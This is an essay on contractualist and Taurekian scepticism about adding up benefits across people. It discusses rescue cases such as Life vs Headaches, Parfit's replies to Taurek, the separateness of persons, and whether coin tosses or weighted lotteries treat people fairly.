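# Contractualist Scepticism About Adding Up Benefits Across People

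## What it means to add up benefits across people

In moral philosophy, aggregation means combining different people's benefits or harms into a total that can outweigh someone else's benefit or harm, such as weighing the sum of a million headaches against one death. Utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the greatest sum of well-being, allows unlimited aggregation. Contractualism, as T. M. Scanlon developed it in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), instead requires people to act in ways they could justify to each person their acts affect. Many contractualists infer that small benefits to many people cannot add up to a reason for leaving one person to suffer a great loss. Philosophers have argued over this since the 1970s, mostly using rescue cases, in which someone can help some people or others, but not everyone, without sacrificing anything themselves.

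Three of these cases recur, and Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, names them. In Life vs Lives, a rescuer can save either one stranger or several others from death, and the common verdict is to save the larger group. In Life vs Headaches, the rescuer can either save one person from death or spare a very large number of people a minor headache. The common verdict is to save the one person, however large the other group is. In Life vs Paraplegias, the rescuer can save either one person from death or many from permanent paralysis of the legs. The common verdict is to let the one person die if there are enough paraplegias to prevent, though Zhang leaves open how many is enough. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, describes the same pattern of belief with permanently bedridden patients in place of the paraplegics.

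A theory that sums benefits across people can explain Life vs Lives, since two deaths are a greater loss than one. It also fits the verdict on Life vs Paraplegias, because enough paraplegias add up to a greater loss than one death. The problem is that the same arithmetic applies to headaches. Suppose a death is a loss of D units of well-being and a headache is a loss of h units, where h is tiny but positive. Any number of headaches greater than D/h then outweighs the death. If D is ten million and h is one, ten million and one headaches outweigh the death, and a larger D only raises the number needed.

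If we refuse to add up benefits at all, we reach the common verdict on Life vs Headaches, because no single headache is nearly as bad as a death, but we don't reach the common verdict in the other two cases. Paraplegia is a smaller loss than death, so we would have to save the one person's life however many people we could save from paraplegia instead. In Life vs Lives, everyone stands to lose the same thing, so comparing people one at a time gives us no reason to favour the larger group. John Taurek, in a famous 1977 article, said he would flip a coin. Bourguignon, Harney and Mossé, in *Partial Aggregation*, see two rival moral ideals behind the verdicts on paralysis and headaches, one that lets burdens add up and one that gives large burdens priority over any number of small ones. Philosophers use the term "limited (or partial) aggregation" for the attempt to keep both verdicts.

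### The basic terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* takes a version of Life vs Lives from Taurek's article. The tide has trapped six swimmers, five on one rock and one on another, and the only lifeguard has time to reach one rock. Each swimmer has a claim on the lifeguard, meaning a reason to be helped that rests on what is at stake for that swimmer. Someone already safe on the beach has no claim. Claims compete when nobody can satisfy them all. On Voorhoeve's account, as set out in Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* (2017), a claim is stronger the more its holder would gain from help and the worse off the holder would be without it. The same dose of pain relief therefore gives a stronger claim to someone who is already badly off.

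A complaint is a person's objection to an option or principle, measured by how much worse off it leaves that person than an available alternative would. If the lifeguard steers for the five, the lone swimmer can complain that the other course would have saved their life. If no boat could have reached the lone swimmer's rock, the swimmer would have been just as badly off but would have had no complaint against the lifeguard's choice.

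The choice between the two rocks is a conflict case, in which helping one group means not helping another group that shares no members with it. In a no-conflict case, the larger group contains the smaller, as when the lifeguard can pick up Ann alone or Ann and Bob together. Under the Pareto principle, one option is better than another if it benefits somebody and leaves nobody worse off. Picking up both is therefore better, because it helps Bob and is no worse for Ann. (Hirose (2013), in *Aggregation and the Separateness of Persons*, notes that economists state the principle in terms of what people prefer, whereas this version concerns what is good for them.) The principle does not settle the choice between the two rocks, because going to the five is worse for the one. So a person can reject every kind of aggregation and still think it better to save Ann and Bob than Ann alone.

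A ranking is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. The same condition applies to "better than". Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, gives the example that if one death is better (less bad) than a million broken legs, and a million broken legs are better than ten billion mild headaches, then one death is better than ten billion mild headaches.

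Norcross lengthens this chain into an argument against anyone who thinks one death is worse than any number of headaches. A sprained ankle is worse than a headache, but enough headaches are worse than one sprained ankle. The same holds for sprains and a broken ankle, and so on up to some severe mutilation. If enough of these mutilations are worse than one death, then by transitivity some finite number of headaches is also worse than a death. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must give up transitivity or find a link that fails. The link most likely to fail is the last one, between mutilation and death. But then a single death would be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe, which Norcross finds incredible and which is hard to reconcile with the common verdict on Life vs Paraplegias.

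Norcross also points to speed limits. We can reasonably suppose that raising one is sometimes for the better, even though it causes a few deaths for the convenience of many. This is weaker evidence than the chain because drivers share both the risk and the convenience, and nobody knows in advance who will die. Someone can therefore accept the higher limit without thinking that convenience outweighs the death of a person already in danger.

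### Comparing, adding and acting

We can compare two people's losses without adding them up. *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*, a paper defending the view that the moral importance of what happens to separate people never sums, borrows an illustration from Taurek. One person runs a hundred metres in twenty seconds, another in nineteen, and Usain Bolt in under ten. Bolt is a far better sprinter than either of them, and the second runner is slightly better than the first. Yet there seems to be no answer to how the two slower runners' combined ability compares with Bolt's. Two people do have a combined weight, however, and a scale will show whether it exceeds a third person's. Curiosity seems to be like sprinting ability in this respect. The young Kurt Gödel, nicknamed Mr Why for his endless questions, may have been much more curious than two other people, but nobody knows what it would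 mean to add their curiosity together and compare it with his.

The paper then argues that moral importance is more like curiosity than like weight. How much an event matters for someone depends in complicated ways on that person's point of view, and such properties tend not to sum. The paper also appeals to an intuition about a show that starts a few minutes late for each of a googol (10^100) viewers because the stage manager was chatting. If small harms summed, the delay would be a moral catastrophe, but it does not feel like one.

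The paper acknowledges that the analogies do not settle the matter. Our intuitions about enormous numbers may be poor, and the feeling about the late show competes with the feeling that a thousand deaths are a disaster in a way that one death is not. Nobody is similarly tempted to think that a thousand slow runners outrun Bolt. The runner analogy establishes only that, although a death is a far greater loss than a headache, it does not follow that there is such a thing as the total of a million headaches. Someone who denies that there is such a total can still rank one person's loss against another's.

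Even if benefits and harms can be totalled across people, and enough headaches are worse than a death, we need a further premise to conclude what anyone should do. Consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, provides one by holding that an act is permissible if no available alternative has better results. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when their results are best. As Norcross observes, they can accept that the world with the extra death and no headaches is better and still deny that anybody may kill to bring it about. But the rescuer in Life vs Headaches kills no one, so a ban on killing cannot explain why the rescuer should save the one. Zhang's individualist explanation is that permissibility depends on what an act means for individual people, so the fact that preventing the headaches produces more well-being does not imply that we ought to prevent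 them.

Tomlin shows how far a ranking of outcomes can differ from a rule for choosing. It would be hard to believe that A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Cyclic choices are less alarming, and even a utilitarian may have to make them. Suppose some good must go to one of several candidates. Other people would be happiest if A got it, less happy with B, and least happy with C, but C would be so miserable at losing to A that this would outweigh everyone else's preference. The utilitarian then picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. The utilitarian can reply that A winning against C, which upsets C, is a different option from A winning against B, so there is no cycle. Opponents of unlimited aggregation can distinguish their own options in the same way. So Norcross's chain, which relies on the transitivity of "better than", does not automatically apply to the question of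 whom to save.

### The separateness of persons

The best-known objection to summing is that it ignores the separateness of persons. Steuwer's *One-by-One* (2020) introduces the idea with two cases inspired by one of Thomas Nagel's. In the first, a child has a painful disability, and the treatment requires the family to move to the city, so the child would lose friends and the comfort of the countryside. The parents may move if the child's long-term gain outweighs the loss. In the second, the parents have two children, one who needs the treatment and a healthy one who would suffer the losses from moving. Weighing the gain against the loss no longer seems to settle whether they should move. Steuwer thinks it plausible that the parents may move even if the healthy child loses somewhat more than the other gains.

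In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) famously objected to adding up benefits across people as if they were one person. A prudent person accepts a loss today for a larger gain later. According to Rawls, utilitarianism extends this rule to a whole society by imagining an impartial spectator who feels everyone's desires as their own, arranges them in one system, and satisfies as much of the system as possible. This treats many people as one, so the theory "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Richard Price had made a similar point in 1758, against the view that public happiness is the only standard of justice. Nagel similarly argued that equal concern should lead us to enter into each person's point of view separately, without merging them into a single whole. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), argued that there is no social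 entity that could undergo a sacrifice for its own good. There are only individuals, and the person who bears the loss gets nothing that makes up for it.

These arguments differ in scope. Nozick was writing about using one person to benefit others, and forbidding that doesn't settle whom a lifeguard should rescue. Rawls conceded that, as far as he had shown by that point in the book, people choosing principles together might still settle on some principle of utility. His objection undermines one argument for utilitarianism, which treats social choice as prudence on a larger scale.

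Utilitarians reply that they do count each person separately and equally. A stranger's pain weighs as much as a friend's, and the total includes everyone. They need not imagine society as a single person. Critics whom Steuwer discusses add that if an uncompensated loss were always objectionable, morality could never require anyone to accept even a small sacrifice for others. Hirose considers various readings of "separateness of persons" and argues that none of them gives a reason to reject aggregation.

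Chappell (2025), in *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, argues that it is the critics of aggregation who fail to respect the separateness of persons. On this view, valuing people separately means having a distinct desire for each person's well-being. Losing one person is then a different loss from losing another, whereas it doesn't matter which of two twenty-dollar bills is lost. Someone with these distinct desires will want five people saved more than one, because the desires add up. Chappell contrasts Amy, who wants each person to flourish, with Jim, who wants only that the worst-off position be less bad and so has no concern for anyone else's suffering once he has found the worst-off person.

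The charge that an additional victim makes no difference is serious, and anyone who refuses to sum has to answer it in Life vs Lives. But Jim does not much resemble a contractualist, who considers every person's objection and asks which is strongest. Amy looks a good deal like Rawls's impartial spectator, since she too settles conflicts between people by weighing desires inside one mind. Her separate concern for each person ensures that every loss counts. The dispute is over whether several people's losses then combine against another person's loss, and a critic of aggregation will not grant that they do just because Amy's desires combine.

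### Contractualism

Contractualism has a different view of what it means to take each person seriously. In Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it would break principles that no one could reasonably reject, where everyone is informed, under no pressure and looking for terms that all could accept. Unlike the parties in Rawls's theory, who choose principles without knowing who they will be, Scanlon's know their own circumstances. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone whom a principle burdens has an objection to it, but a reasonable person withdraws the objection on seeing that every alternative would burden somebody else more. This step compares two people's burdens without adding any together. Objections can also rest on disrespect or unfairness, as when a principle assigns burdens by race. Because people can object only on their own behalf, a limit that philosophers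 call the individualist restriction, the weak objections of a million people with headaches do not combine into a strong one.

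## Taurek's arguments that numbers do not count

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines owning a supply of a life-saving drug. Six strangers will die without it. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, while the other five need only a fifth each. Contrary to what most people think, Taurek holds that the owner has no duty to save the five, and would have none even if there were fifty of them. This is numbers scepticism, the view that when only one group can be saved, there is no duty to save the larger one merely because it is larger. A sceptic can still allow the owner to save the five. Taurek himself would flip a coin to give everyone an equal chance, but Muñoz (2024) points out in *Each Counts for One* that Taurek never says the owner must.

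The case comes from Philippa Foot, and G. E. M. Anscombe had already challenged the usual verdict on it in "Who is Wronged?", a short note of 1967. Anscombe observed that if the owner gives the drug to the one, none of the five can complain of being wronged. Taurek came across the note only after writing his article. Muñoz (2022) explains in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value* that Anscombe thought it perfectly intelligible to save the five because there are more of them, though nobody has to. Taurek goes further and holds that someone equally concerned for all six has no reason to prefer the five.

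Even if the owner would wrong nobody, it doesn't follow that the owner may save either group. *Taurek's Three Arguments*, a set of course notes from the University of Pittsburgh, distinguishes justice, which means respecting people's rights, from charity, which means responding to their needs. If none of the six strangers has a right to the drug, an owner who pours it down the sink violates nobody's rights but fails terribly in charity. So Taurek has to show that charity doesn't favour the five either, and he gives three arguments for this.

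### Saving someone you like

People who think we should save the greater number usually add "other things being equal", and they allow exceptions. David might be about to discover a wonder drug, so that his death would be a worse loss. Or the owner might be David's parent, or have a contract with him. Taurek considers a much weaker tie, in which David is merely someone the owner knows and likes. He then argues as follows:

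1. The owner may save David because he knows and likes him.
2. Liking David neither makes David's death a worse thing nor obliges the owner to save him.
3. A real duty to save five people would not give way to a mere liking.
4. So the owner has no duty to save the five, and this is still true if David is a stranger.

Taurek needs to rule out an obligation to David because it would make saving him compulsory, and people who share the intuition think only that saving him is allowed. If David and one stranger were in danger, Taurek would save David, but he wouldn't say that morality required it. To support the third premise, he supposes that the five had a contract for the drug. The owner's fondness for David would then make it harder to hand the drug over, but it wouldn't release him from the contract. Similarly, an army doctor with the last of the army's supply couldn't give it to a foreign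 friend while five soldiers died. In the original case, however, the owner would have to tell the five that he would be obliged to save them if he didn't happen to prefer David. Taurek infers that the owner never had an obligation to the five.

*Innumerate Ethics* (Parfit 1978) was the first published reply to give this argument close attention, and the most influential. Parfit asks how much David matters to the owner. If David is a mere acquaintance, Parfit grants that a preference could not cancel a duty to save five lives, but he argues that we should then conclude that the owner may not save David. Few people are so sure that we may let five people die to save an acquaintance that they would give up the duty to save five strangers rather than one.

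If David is someone the owner loves, it is much more plausible that the owner is permitted to save him. But the owner then has more than a mere preference, since losing someone we love is one of the worst things that can happen to us. A duty can be real even if it doesn't require us to accept a loss that great. Parfit adds that contracts and military service create special obligations, which may bind us even when they require a heavy sacrifice, and that the duty to save strangers need not be this demanding.

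Taurek's descriptions of David make it easy to miss the difference between a friend and someone we merely know and like. The Pittsburgh notes take David to be someone like the mailman or an old philosophy teacher, and suggest that the case would change if he were a friend, since friends may have rights against each other. But Taurek calls David a friend several times. The argument needs two premises to be true of the same David, but each is attractive under a different description of him: that we may save him seems right if he is a friend, and that our reason for doing so is feeble seems right if he is only someone we "know and like".

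The lawyer and philosopher Charles Fried, who sided with Taurek, objected that Parfit's criticisms depend on the utilitarian idea that there is no difference between doing one's duty and going beyond it. Parfit (1979), in *Correspondence*, answered that they depend on there being such a difference, because he held that we may be permitted not to save the five if saving them would be too great a sacrifice. He also argued that we can be criticised for how we do something even when doing it is optional. Suppose I could save either Fried's life or his umbrella, and either rescue would take heroic self-sacrifice. Nobody could criticise me for doing neither, but they could criticise me for saving the umbrella. In the same way, someone who has no duty to make a heroic rescue may still have to save five rather than one if they make it, provided that saving the five requires no greater sacrifice.

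### Doing for David what he may do for himself

For readers who think it wrong to save David even if he is a friend, Taurek changes the case so that the drug belongs to David. He imagines one of the five trying to persuade David to give it up. This stranger admits that his own future happiness wouldn't be worth David's life, since David can expect to be about as happy. But he argues that the other four will be happy too, and that David can't expect to be as happy as all five put together. Taurek finds this reasoning absurd. He thinks David may keep his drug, and that the five would be murderers if they took it by force.

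Taurek argues that if David may keep the drug for himself, then someone else who owns it may give it to him. His general principle is that if you may spare yourself a loss rather than spare a stranger some other loss, a third party with no special obligations may make the same choice for you. He asks why it should be wrong for someone else to care as much about David's welfare as David does.

The Pittsburgh notes interpret this as a principle about accomplices. If David may save himself, he may do so with help, and then the helper may simply save him. This sounds reasonable because we don't usually blame people for helping others do what they are entitled to do. But when David drinks his own drug, he is declining to give up his life. The helper's life is not at stake, so a helper who owns the drug could give it to the five without making a comparable sacrifice.

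Parfit's reply turns on this difference. He starts with a choice between one stranger's life and another stranger's arm, which Taurek also discusses. Three claims are in play:

- If it would cost us nothing to save either, we ought to save the first stranger's life rather than the second stranger's arm.
- We are not obliged to save a stranger's life at the cost of our own arm.
- Whether we ought to save the stranger's life cannot depend on whether it would cost us nothing or cost us our own arm.

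We can't accept all three. Stern utilitarians drop the second and think we should give up the arm. Taurek drops the first. He says he wouldn't think it wrong to save the second stranger's arm and let the other stranger die. Parfit thinks most people would much rather drop the third. The permission to save one's own arm is agent-relative, meaning that each person may give some priority to *their own* welfare. So I may save my arm, and the second stranger may save theirs, but it doesn't follow that I may save the second stranger's arm instead of the other stranger's life.

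Taurek already accepts that some obligations work like this. Parents must give priority to their own children, but it doesn't follow that everyone must give priority to those children. He never explains why permissions should be different. His remark about taking the same interest in David's welfare as David does doesn't help much. It could mean caring about David as much as David cares about himself, but then David is someone we love deeply, and the case is the same as the friend's. Or it could mean that we may give any stranger's welfare as much priority as that stranger may, but this is what Taurek needs to prove.

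Taurek suspects that people resist his view about the arm because they half believe they should give up their own arms to save a stranger. He thinks they doubt that they could bring themselves to do it, and so are reluctant to demand it of others. When they imagine being a third party, they have no arm to lose, and they say what they really think. This may be true of some people, but it doesn't explain those who are equally confident that they needn't give up an arm and that a bystander should save the life.

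Parfit also attributes to Taurek, perhaps unfairly, the view that we need not relieve one stranger's agony rather than another's minor pain. Taurek says that when the gap between two people's losses is wide enough, he would prevent the larger loss, and the person facing the smaller one should want him to. Muñoz reads him as thinking it better to spare one person a giant harm than to spare another a nuisance. But Taurek does hold that a rescuer may save one stranger's arm rather than another's life, and that verdict is bad enough to count against his principle. It also separates him from most contractualists, who would compare the two strangers' losses and save the one who will otherwise die. Taurek's principle would excuse a rescuer from acting on that comparison whenever the person with less to lose would be permitted to prevent his own loss instead. David may keep his own drug, as Parfit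 agrees, but we should reject the principle that extends this permission to everyone else.

### Worse for whom?

The simplest argument for saving the five is that five deaths are worse than one and we should prevent the worse outcome. Taurek has David respond by asking for whom it is worse. It would be worse for each of the five if only David survived, and worse for David if the five survived instead. Taurek does not wish to call either outcome worse without saying for whom, or relative to what purpose.

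Taurek admits that he can't give a satisfactory account of what people mean when they say something is worse, period. But he thinks anyone who says this about an outcome is committed to the claim that everybody ought to prefer the alternative, and that it is a moral shortcoming not to. David prefers the outcome in which he lives and the five die, and this is not a moral shortcoming. So the deaths of the five can't be worse, period, than the death of David.

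Parfit sets out the resulting argument. Special obligations aside, our only moral reason to prevent an outcome is that it would be worse than the alternative. Losing the five would be no worse than losing David. So we have no moral reason to save the five rather than David.

If Taurek thinks that no outcome is ever impersonally worse than another, it follows that we have no moral reason to prevent anything, even a disaster that would be worse for every single person. He could avoid this conclusion by giving up the claim that an outcome's badness is our only reason to prevent it. Muñoz shows how he might do this. If we can save either Ann alone or both Ann and Bob, anyone who cares about Bob will want to save both. Our reason is that Bob would otherwise die, and this requires no view about which outcome is impersonally better.

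This seems to me the most natural way to develop Taurek's view, but it changes what he has to prove. Concern for Bob gives us a reason to save Bob, and in the drug case concern for each of the five gives us a reason to save that person. So we have five reasons on one side and one on the other. Taurek may still be right that the five reasons don't combine, but he can't show this just by denying that some outcomes are worse, period.

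Parfit also denies that there must be something wrong with a person who prefers the worse of two outcomes. The preference may be acceptable if the better outcome would require too great a sacrifice from that person, and dying is certainly a great sacrifice. David can think, "It would be worse if those five died, and I still hope that I'm the one who lives." Taurek has no argument against this. He is right that David isn't morally deficient, but we can agree and still think that five deaths are worse than one.

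### Whether suffering adds up

Taurek also doubts that five deaths are worse than one because nobody suffers all five. He asks you to imagine that a stranger will be spared some pain if you agree to undergo a greater one. You have no reason to agree, and Taurek thinks it would be cowardly of the stranger to ask. Any number of other strangers who would also be spared a lesser pain would each have the same poor case. If none of them can give you a good reason to suffer for their sake, Taurek says, they can't give you one by pointing out how many of them there are. He writes that "suffering is not additive in this way." Many people having minor headaches doesn't mean that anyone has a migraine, and each of five people who die loses no more because four others have died too.

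Parfit replies that people who add up suffering claim only that many headaches might together be *as bad as* a migraine, not that they are one. We make such judgments about our own lives, however roughly. I might decide that fifty minor headaches would be worse than one migraine, and it would be natural to say that I'd suffer more in total if I had the headaches. Suppose instead that fifty people have one of these headaches each. If each headache is about as bad as before, there is about as much suffering as before. According to Parfit, "sum of suffering" means the same in both cases, so if Taurek understands it in the first, he must understand it in the second.

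Taurek often compares different people's pains, and even talks about one person's pain being fifty times more intense than other people's. So he doesn't share the objection, which some economists would make, that we can't compare one person's headache with another's.

Parfit finds the same mistake in C. S. Lewis's *The Problem of Pain*. Lewis imagines two people sitting side by side, each with a toothache of intensity x. He says we may call the total 2x, but nobody feels 2x, so a million fellow sufferers add no more pain. Parfit asks why we shouldn't also insist that someone must feel the total all at once. A momentary pain might not bother anyone, however intense, so on that view we could say that the universe has never contained any suffering worth minding. Since pain that continues tomorrow is obviously more pain, it's hard to see why another person's pain isn't more pain too.

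Parfit therefore suggests that Taurek may really be making the moral claim that there is more pain when fifty people have headaches than when one does, but that this is no worse. Parfit says he can't think of anyone else who accepts this, apart from Lewis.

Taurek wrote a reply, published posthumously in *Principles and persons* (2021), a volume of essays in Parfit's honour edited by Jeff McMahan and others. He maintained that pain and suffering are magnitudes that can't be added across individuals, rather than retreating to the moral claim, and he suspected that the supposed total was a metaphysical fiction. Muñoz reports that Taurek had similar doubts about collective beauty, skill and talent, which recall the example of the two slow runners and Usain Bolt.

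But Parfit argued that we already add pain, at least within a life, and this is where it seems to differ from beauty and skill. If I have had three headaches this week and you have had one just like them, I have had more pain than you. If three people have had one each, they have had more pain between them than you have. I don't see what is fictional about that. Taurek does have a reason why it should matter less. When the three headaches are all mine, my week was worse than yours, and I might reasonably have accepted a bad toothache to avoid it. When they belong to three people, nobody had a worse week than you. The separateness of persons is again a reason to doubt that the total matters, but not a reason to doubt that it exists.

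Taurek thought that his view was a natural extension of what most people believe about unequal harms. Suppose we believe that we should save one person from a day of agony rather than save any number of other people from a day of minor pain. Parfit considers two ways to explain this belief. The first is that no number of minor pains could be as great an evil as the agony, much as John Henry Newman thought that all mankind's suffering in extreme agony would be less bad than a single venial sin. But a thousand days of minor pain would be worse for the one person than a day of agony, and he would choose the agony. It would be strange if enough minor pains could be worse than the agony when he had them all, but not when other people had them. The second is that pains below some threshold don't matter morally, but this doesn't help if each of the minor pains is bad enough to matter a little.

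Parfit points out that we can refuse to trade one person's agony for any number of minor pains without agreeing with Taurek that the pains of different people don't add up morally. We may have to agree with Taurek if we think that we should always prevent the worse outcome. But we can instead say that the most urgent claim is not always the one whose satisfaction would prevent the worst outcome, and perhaps that people who would otherwise be worst off have priority. We can then still save a million people from some harm rather than save one person from the same harm. This helps contractualists, because they can accept the usual verdict about Life vs Headaches without accepting Taurek's verdict about Life vs Lives, though they still have to explain why the larger group should win when the claims are equally strong.

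Drawing on the last paragraph of Taurek's reply, Muñoz conjectures that no convincing argument from neutral premises will settle whether numbers count. The exchange about suffering gives this some support. Parfit can show that it makes sense to speak of a total, but someone who cares only about how bad things are for each person can understand him perfectly and be unmoved.

### People and objects

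Taurek's deepest objection is that counting numbers treats people like valuable objects. If a fire threatened five objects in one room and one in another, and he valued all six equally, he would save the five because together they are worth five times as much to him as the one. He can't think about people this way. He cares about what happens to them mainly because they care about it, as he would in their place, so he is concerned with "the loss to the individual", not "the loss of the individual". A person's loss of an arm matters to him because that person will miss it, whereas he would care about Michelangelo's Pietà losing an arm even though the statue can't miss anything.

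I think he is right about this, and a rescuer who thought of the six strangers as units of a precious substance would have missed something. But the conclusion about numbers doesn't follow. Somebody who counts numbers can agree that David's death matters because of what David will lose, and that each of the other five deaths matters because of what that person will lose. The five losses are then five separate things to care about, and none is a replacement for another. Chappell thinks a good person cares about people in this way, and it leads to saving the five. Taurek's conclusion also requires that separate concerns for different people never combine to outweigh a concern for someone else, and the contrast with objects doesn't establish that.

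### The evacuation ship

Taurek knew that many readers would think his view absurd in some cases. In one such case, a volcano is erupting on an island with many people at the north end and a handful at the south end. The captain of the only Coast Guard evacuation ship follows Taurek's view, flips a coin, and sails south. These readers would say that he surely had a duty to go north.

Taurek doesn't deny it, but he explains it differently. The ship belongs to the islanders, who have an equal right to benefit from it, so the captain must follow a policy that they could all have agreed to in advance. If they don't know where they will be when the volcano erupts, they will agree to save as many people as possible, because this gives each of them the best chance. Suppose there are six people, each equally likely to end up in any of six places, and five of the places are at the north end. Sailing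 north gives each person a five in six chance of rescue, while flipping a coin gives each only one in two. Everyone can accept the policy for their own sake, without thinking that the deaths of the many would be worse than the deaths of the few.

This works only while people don't know where they will be. If a few islanders live permanently in the south, a policy of saving the larger number will always leave them behind, and they have no reason of their own to prefer it. Taurek thinks they could fairly insist on an equal chance of rescue or a smaller contribution to the cost of the ship. He sees no point in the northerners appealing to morality to persuade them, and says it would be less hypocritical just to force them.

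Parfit agrees that it would be unfair to make David pay his share of a rescue service that will always save the other five, but he doesn't think we should respond by flipping a coin. Suppose David stands to lose only his umbrella. It would still be unfair to charge him for a service that will always save five lives before his umbrella, but we obviously shouldn't flip a coin between five lives and an umbrella. Instead, the five should pay David's share.

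## Coin tosses, weighted lotteries and equal treatment

Taurek would toss a coin between David and the five because all six would then have the same chance of living, which he thinks best expresses equal concern for them. Some philosophers prefer a lottery that favours the larger group, and most people would simply save the five. The three procedures compare as follows:

| Procedure | David's chance | Chance for each of the five | Average number saved |
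|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Lottery weighted by group size | 1/6 | 5/6 | about 4.33 |
| Always save the five | 0 | 1 | 5 |

In the weighted lottery, each group's chance of being saved is its share of the people in danger, so the average number saved is (1/6 × 1) + (5/6 × 5). Always saving the five would save two-thirds of a life more on average than this lottery, and two lives more than the coin toss.

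Adams (2020), in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries*, describes Jens Timmermann's version of the weighted lottery, in which David and the five each have one ticket and a one-in-six chance of winning. If one of the five wins, the rescuer saves that person and then the other four, since David has already lost and saving them makes him no worse off. Each of the five is therefore five times as likely to survive as David, which may not look like equal treatment. But they have this advantage because they can be saved together, and none of their tickets is more likely to win than his. So people who want equal chances have to decide whether they mean equal chances of winning the draw or equal chances of survival.

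### Equal chances of survival

Equal chances of survival can't be all that matters, because a rescuer who saves nobody also gives everyone the same chance. Defenders of the coin toss therefore want everyone to have the *greatest* equal chance, which in the drug case is 1/2. Bradley, in *Saving People and Flipping Coins*, imagines that Batman follows this rule. The Joker will divide three hostages at random into a pair and a single hostage, and kill whichever group Batman doesn't choose. Each hostage has a two-thirds chance of living if Batman chooses the pair before the division, but only a one-half chance if he waits until he knows who is alone and then tosses a coin.

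Taurek could say, as he does about the evacuation ship, that Batman should follow the policy that all three hostages would have accepted beforehand. But then tossing a coin is appropriate only if the person who ends up alone was less likely than the others to be in the larger group, and a rescuer will often not know whether this was so.

Giving people equal chances can also make it much less likely that anyone survives when one person is harder to save. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* (Lawlor 2006) describes a rescuer who can swim to Smith, with a 10% chance of success, or to Jones, with a 20% chance. A critic suggested that a believer in equal chances should tie bricks to their feet before swimming to Jones. The rescuer could equalise the chances without bricks by using a lottery that picks Smith two-thirds of the time, which gives each of them a chance of about 6.7%. But if the chances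 of success were 0.01% for Smith and 99.99% for Jones, the rescuer would have to swim to Smith almost every time to equalise their chances of survival, and both would almost always drown.

Lawlor replies that Taurek was answering a question about one particular situation, not proposing a general principle. That is fair to Taurek, but whatever makes equal chances valuable in the drug case is presumably present in this case too, and here we should obviously give up equal chances to save Jones.

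### Broome's account of fairness

Broome (1998) says in *Kamm on fairness* that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving one person and saving five, but that we should save the five anyway, because the greater good of saving them overrides fairness. Piller sets out the theory behind this verdict in *Treating Broome Fairly*. In Broome's sense, a person has a claim to a good if we owe it to them, perhaps because of need, a right or a debt of gratitude. On this theory, fairness requires us to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. It is entirely comparative, so if people have equal claims, fairness doesn't depend on how much they get as long as they all get the same. If there isn't enough of a drug for everyone with an equal claim to it, the perfectly fair thing to do would be to pour it down the sink, so that no one gets any.

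Broome doesn't think we should withhold the drug from everyone. Claims also give us a reason to satisfy them that is separate from fairness, and the more of them we satisfy the better. If we use the drug, some people will get it and others with equal claims won't, so the outcome will be unfair. Tossing a coin partly makes up for this, because giving everyone the same chance is one way of treating them equally.

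Piller stresses that a chance of a good is not a share of it. Two people can each have half a cake, but if they each get half a chance of a drug, one of them will get all of it. Children who can't agree on a family outing may therefore prefer to stay at home rather than draw lots and see a sibling win. On Broome's theory, staying at home is fairer, though their parents may reasonably think that one happy child is worth some unfairness.

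There is no formula for weighing fairness against benefits. When we can save either of two people, tossing a coin is fairer than just picking one and saves as many lives. When we can save either one person or five, tossing a coin saves two fewer people on average than choosing the five, and Broome thinks that saving the five matters more than the fairness of the toss.

Broome favours weighted lotteries in some cases, but the weights depend on the strength of people's claims, not the size of their groups. David's claim is as strong as anyone's, so this theory doesn't support the lottery that gives him a 1/6 chance. Brad Hooker objected that even the lotteries Broome does favour are implausible. If I need a medicine to save my little finger and you need it to save your life, why should I have even a 1/1000 chance of getting it? Piller answers that fairness applies to the outcome as well as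 the procedure. It would be much more unfair for me to get the medicine than for you, so when claims are this unequal, it is fairer to satisfy the stronger one without a lottery.

Broome's argument for saving the five depends on their lives adding up to a greater good. Someone who doesn't believe in such totals can accept everything Broome says about fairness, but then has no reason to override the coin toss. To justify saving the five, they would need to show that fairness itself favours doing so.

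Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, suggests a different ordering that makes this possibility important. On this view, a lottery's contribution to fairness counts only once the outcome is as fair as it can be. If saving the five is a fairer outcome than saving David, the fairness of tossing a coin can't compensate for the less fair outcome of saving David.

### Whether saving more people is more equal

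Nien-hê Hsieh, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman, whose argument Muñoz discusses, think that we come closer to equality by saving the larger group. They imagine a commander who can get armour either to an outpost with one soldier or to an outpost with five, and any soldier without armour will die. They say that ideally every soldier would have armour, but since the commander can't manage that, the next best thing is to spread it as widely as possible.

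Whether this is closer to equality depends on how we measure inequality. We can write 1 for someone who survives and 0 for someone who dies, so that saving the one gives (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and saving the five gives (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Larry Temkin's measure adds up the differences between every pair of people. Each outcome has five pairs in which one person lives and the other dies, so the two are equally unequal. Letting everyone die is perfectly equal on this measure. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, in effect divides these differences by the total amount of the good. It is 5/6 if we save the one and 1/6 if we save the five. If the choice is between saving 100 people and saving 101, the coefficient is about 0.50 either way, which might explain why tossing a coin seems more reasonable in that case.

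But when people either live or die, the Gini coefficient is always the proportion who die, or (N − k)/N if we save k people out of N. Choosing the outcome with the lower coefficient is therefore the same as choosing the one with more survivors, and a number sceptic has no more reason to accept the measure than to accept the conclusion. Economists have independent reasons to like the Gini coefficient, such as the fact that it stays the same if everyone's income doubles, but it is hard to see how this bears on survival, since nobody can have twice as much of it.

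Muñoz suggests that the three philosophers may be thinking of straight-line distance from the ideal in which all six live. That distance is √5, or about 2.24, if we save the one, and 1 if we save the five. Taurek could instead look only at the largest shortfall any single person suffers, which is 1 in both cases. But then saving all five would be no closer to the ideal than saving only one of those five. To avoid this, Taurek could deny that closeness to equality is a single number.

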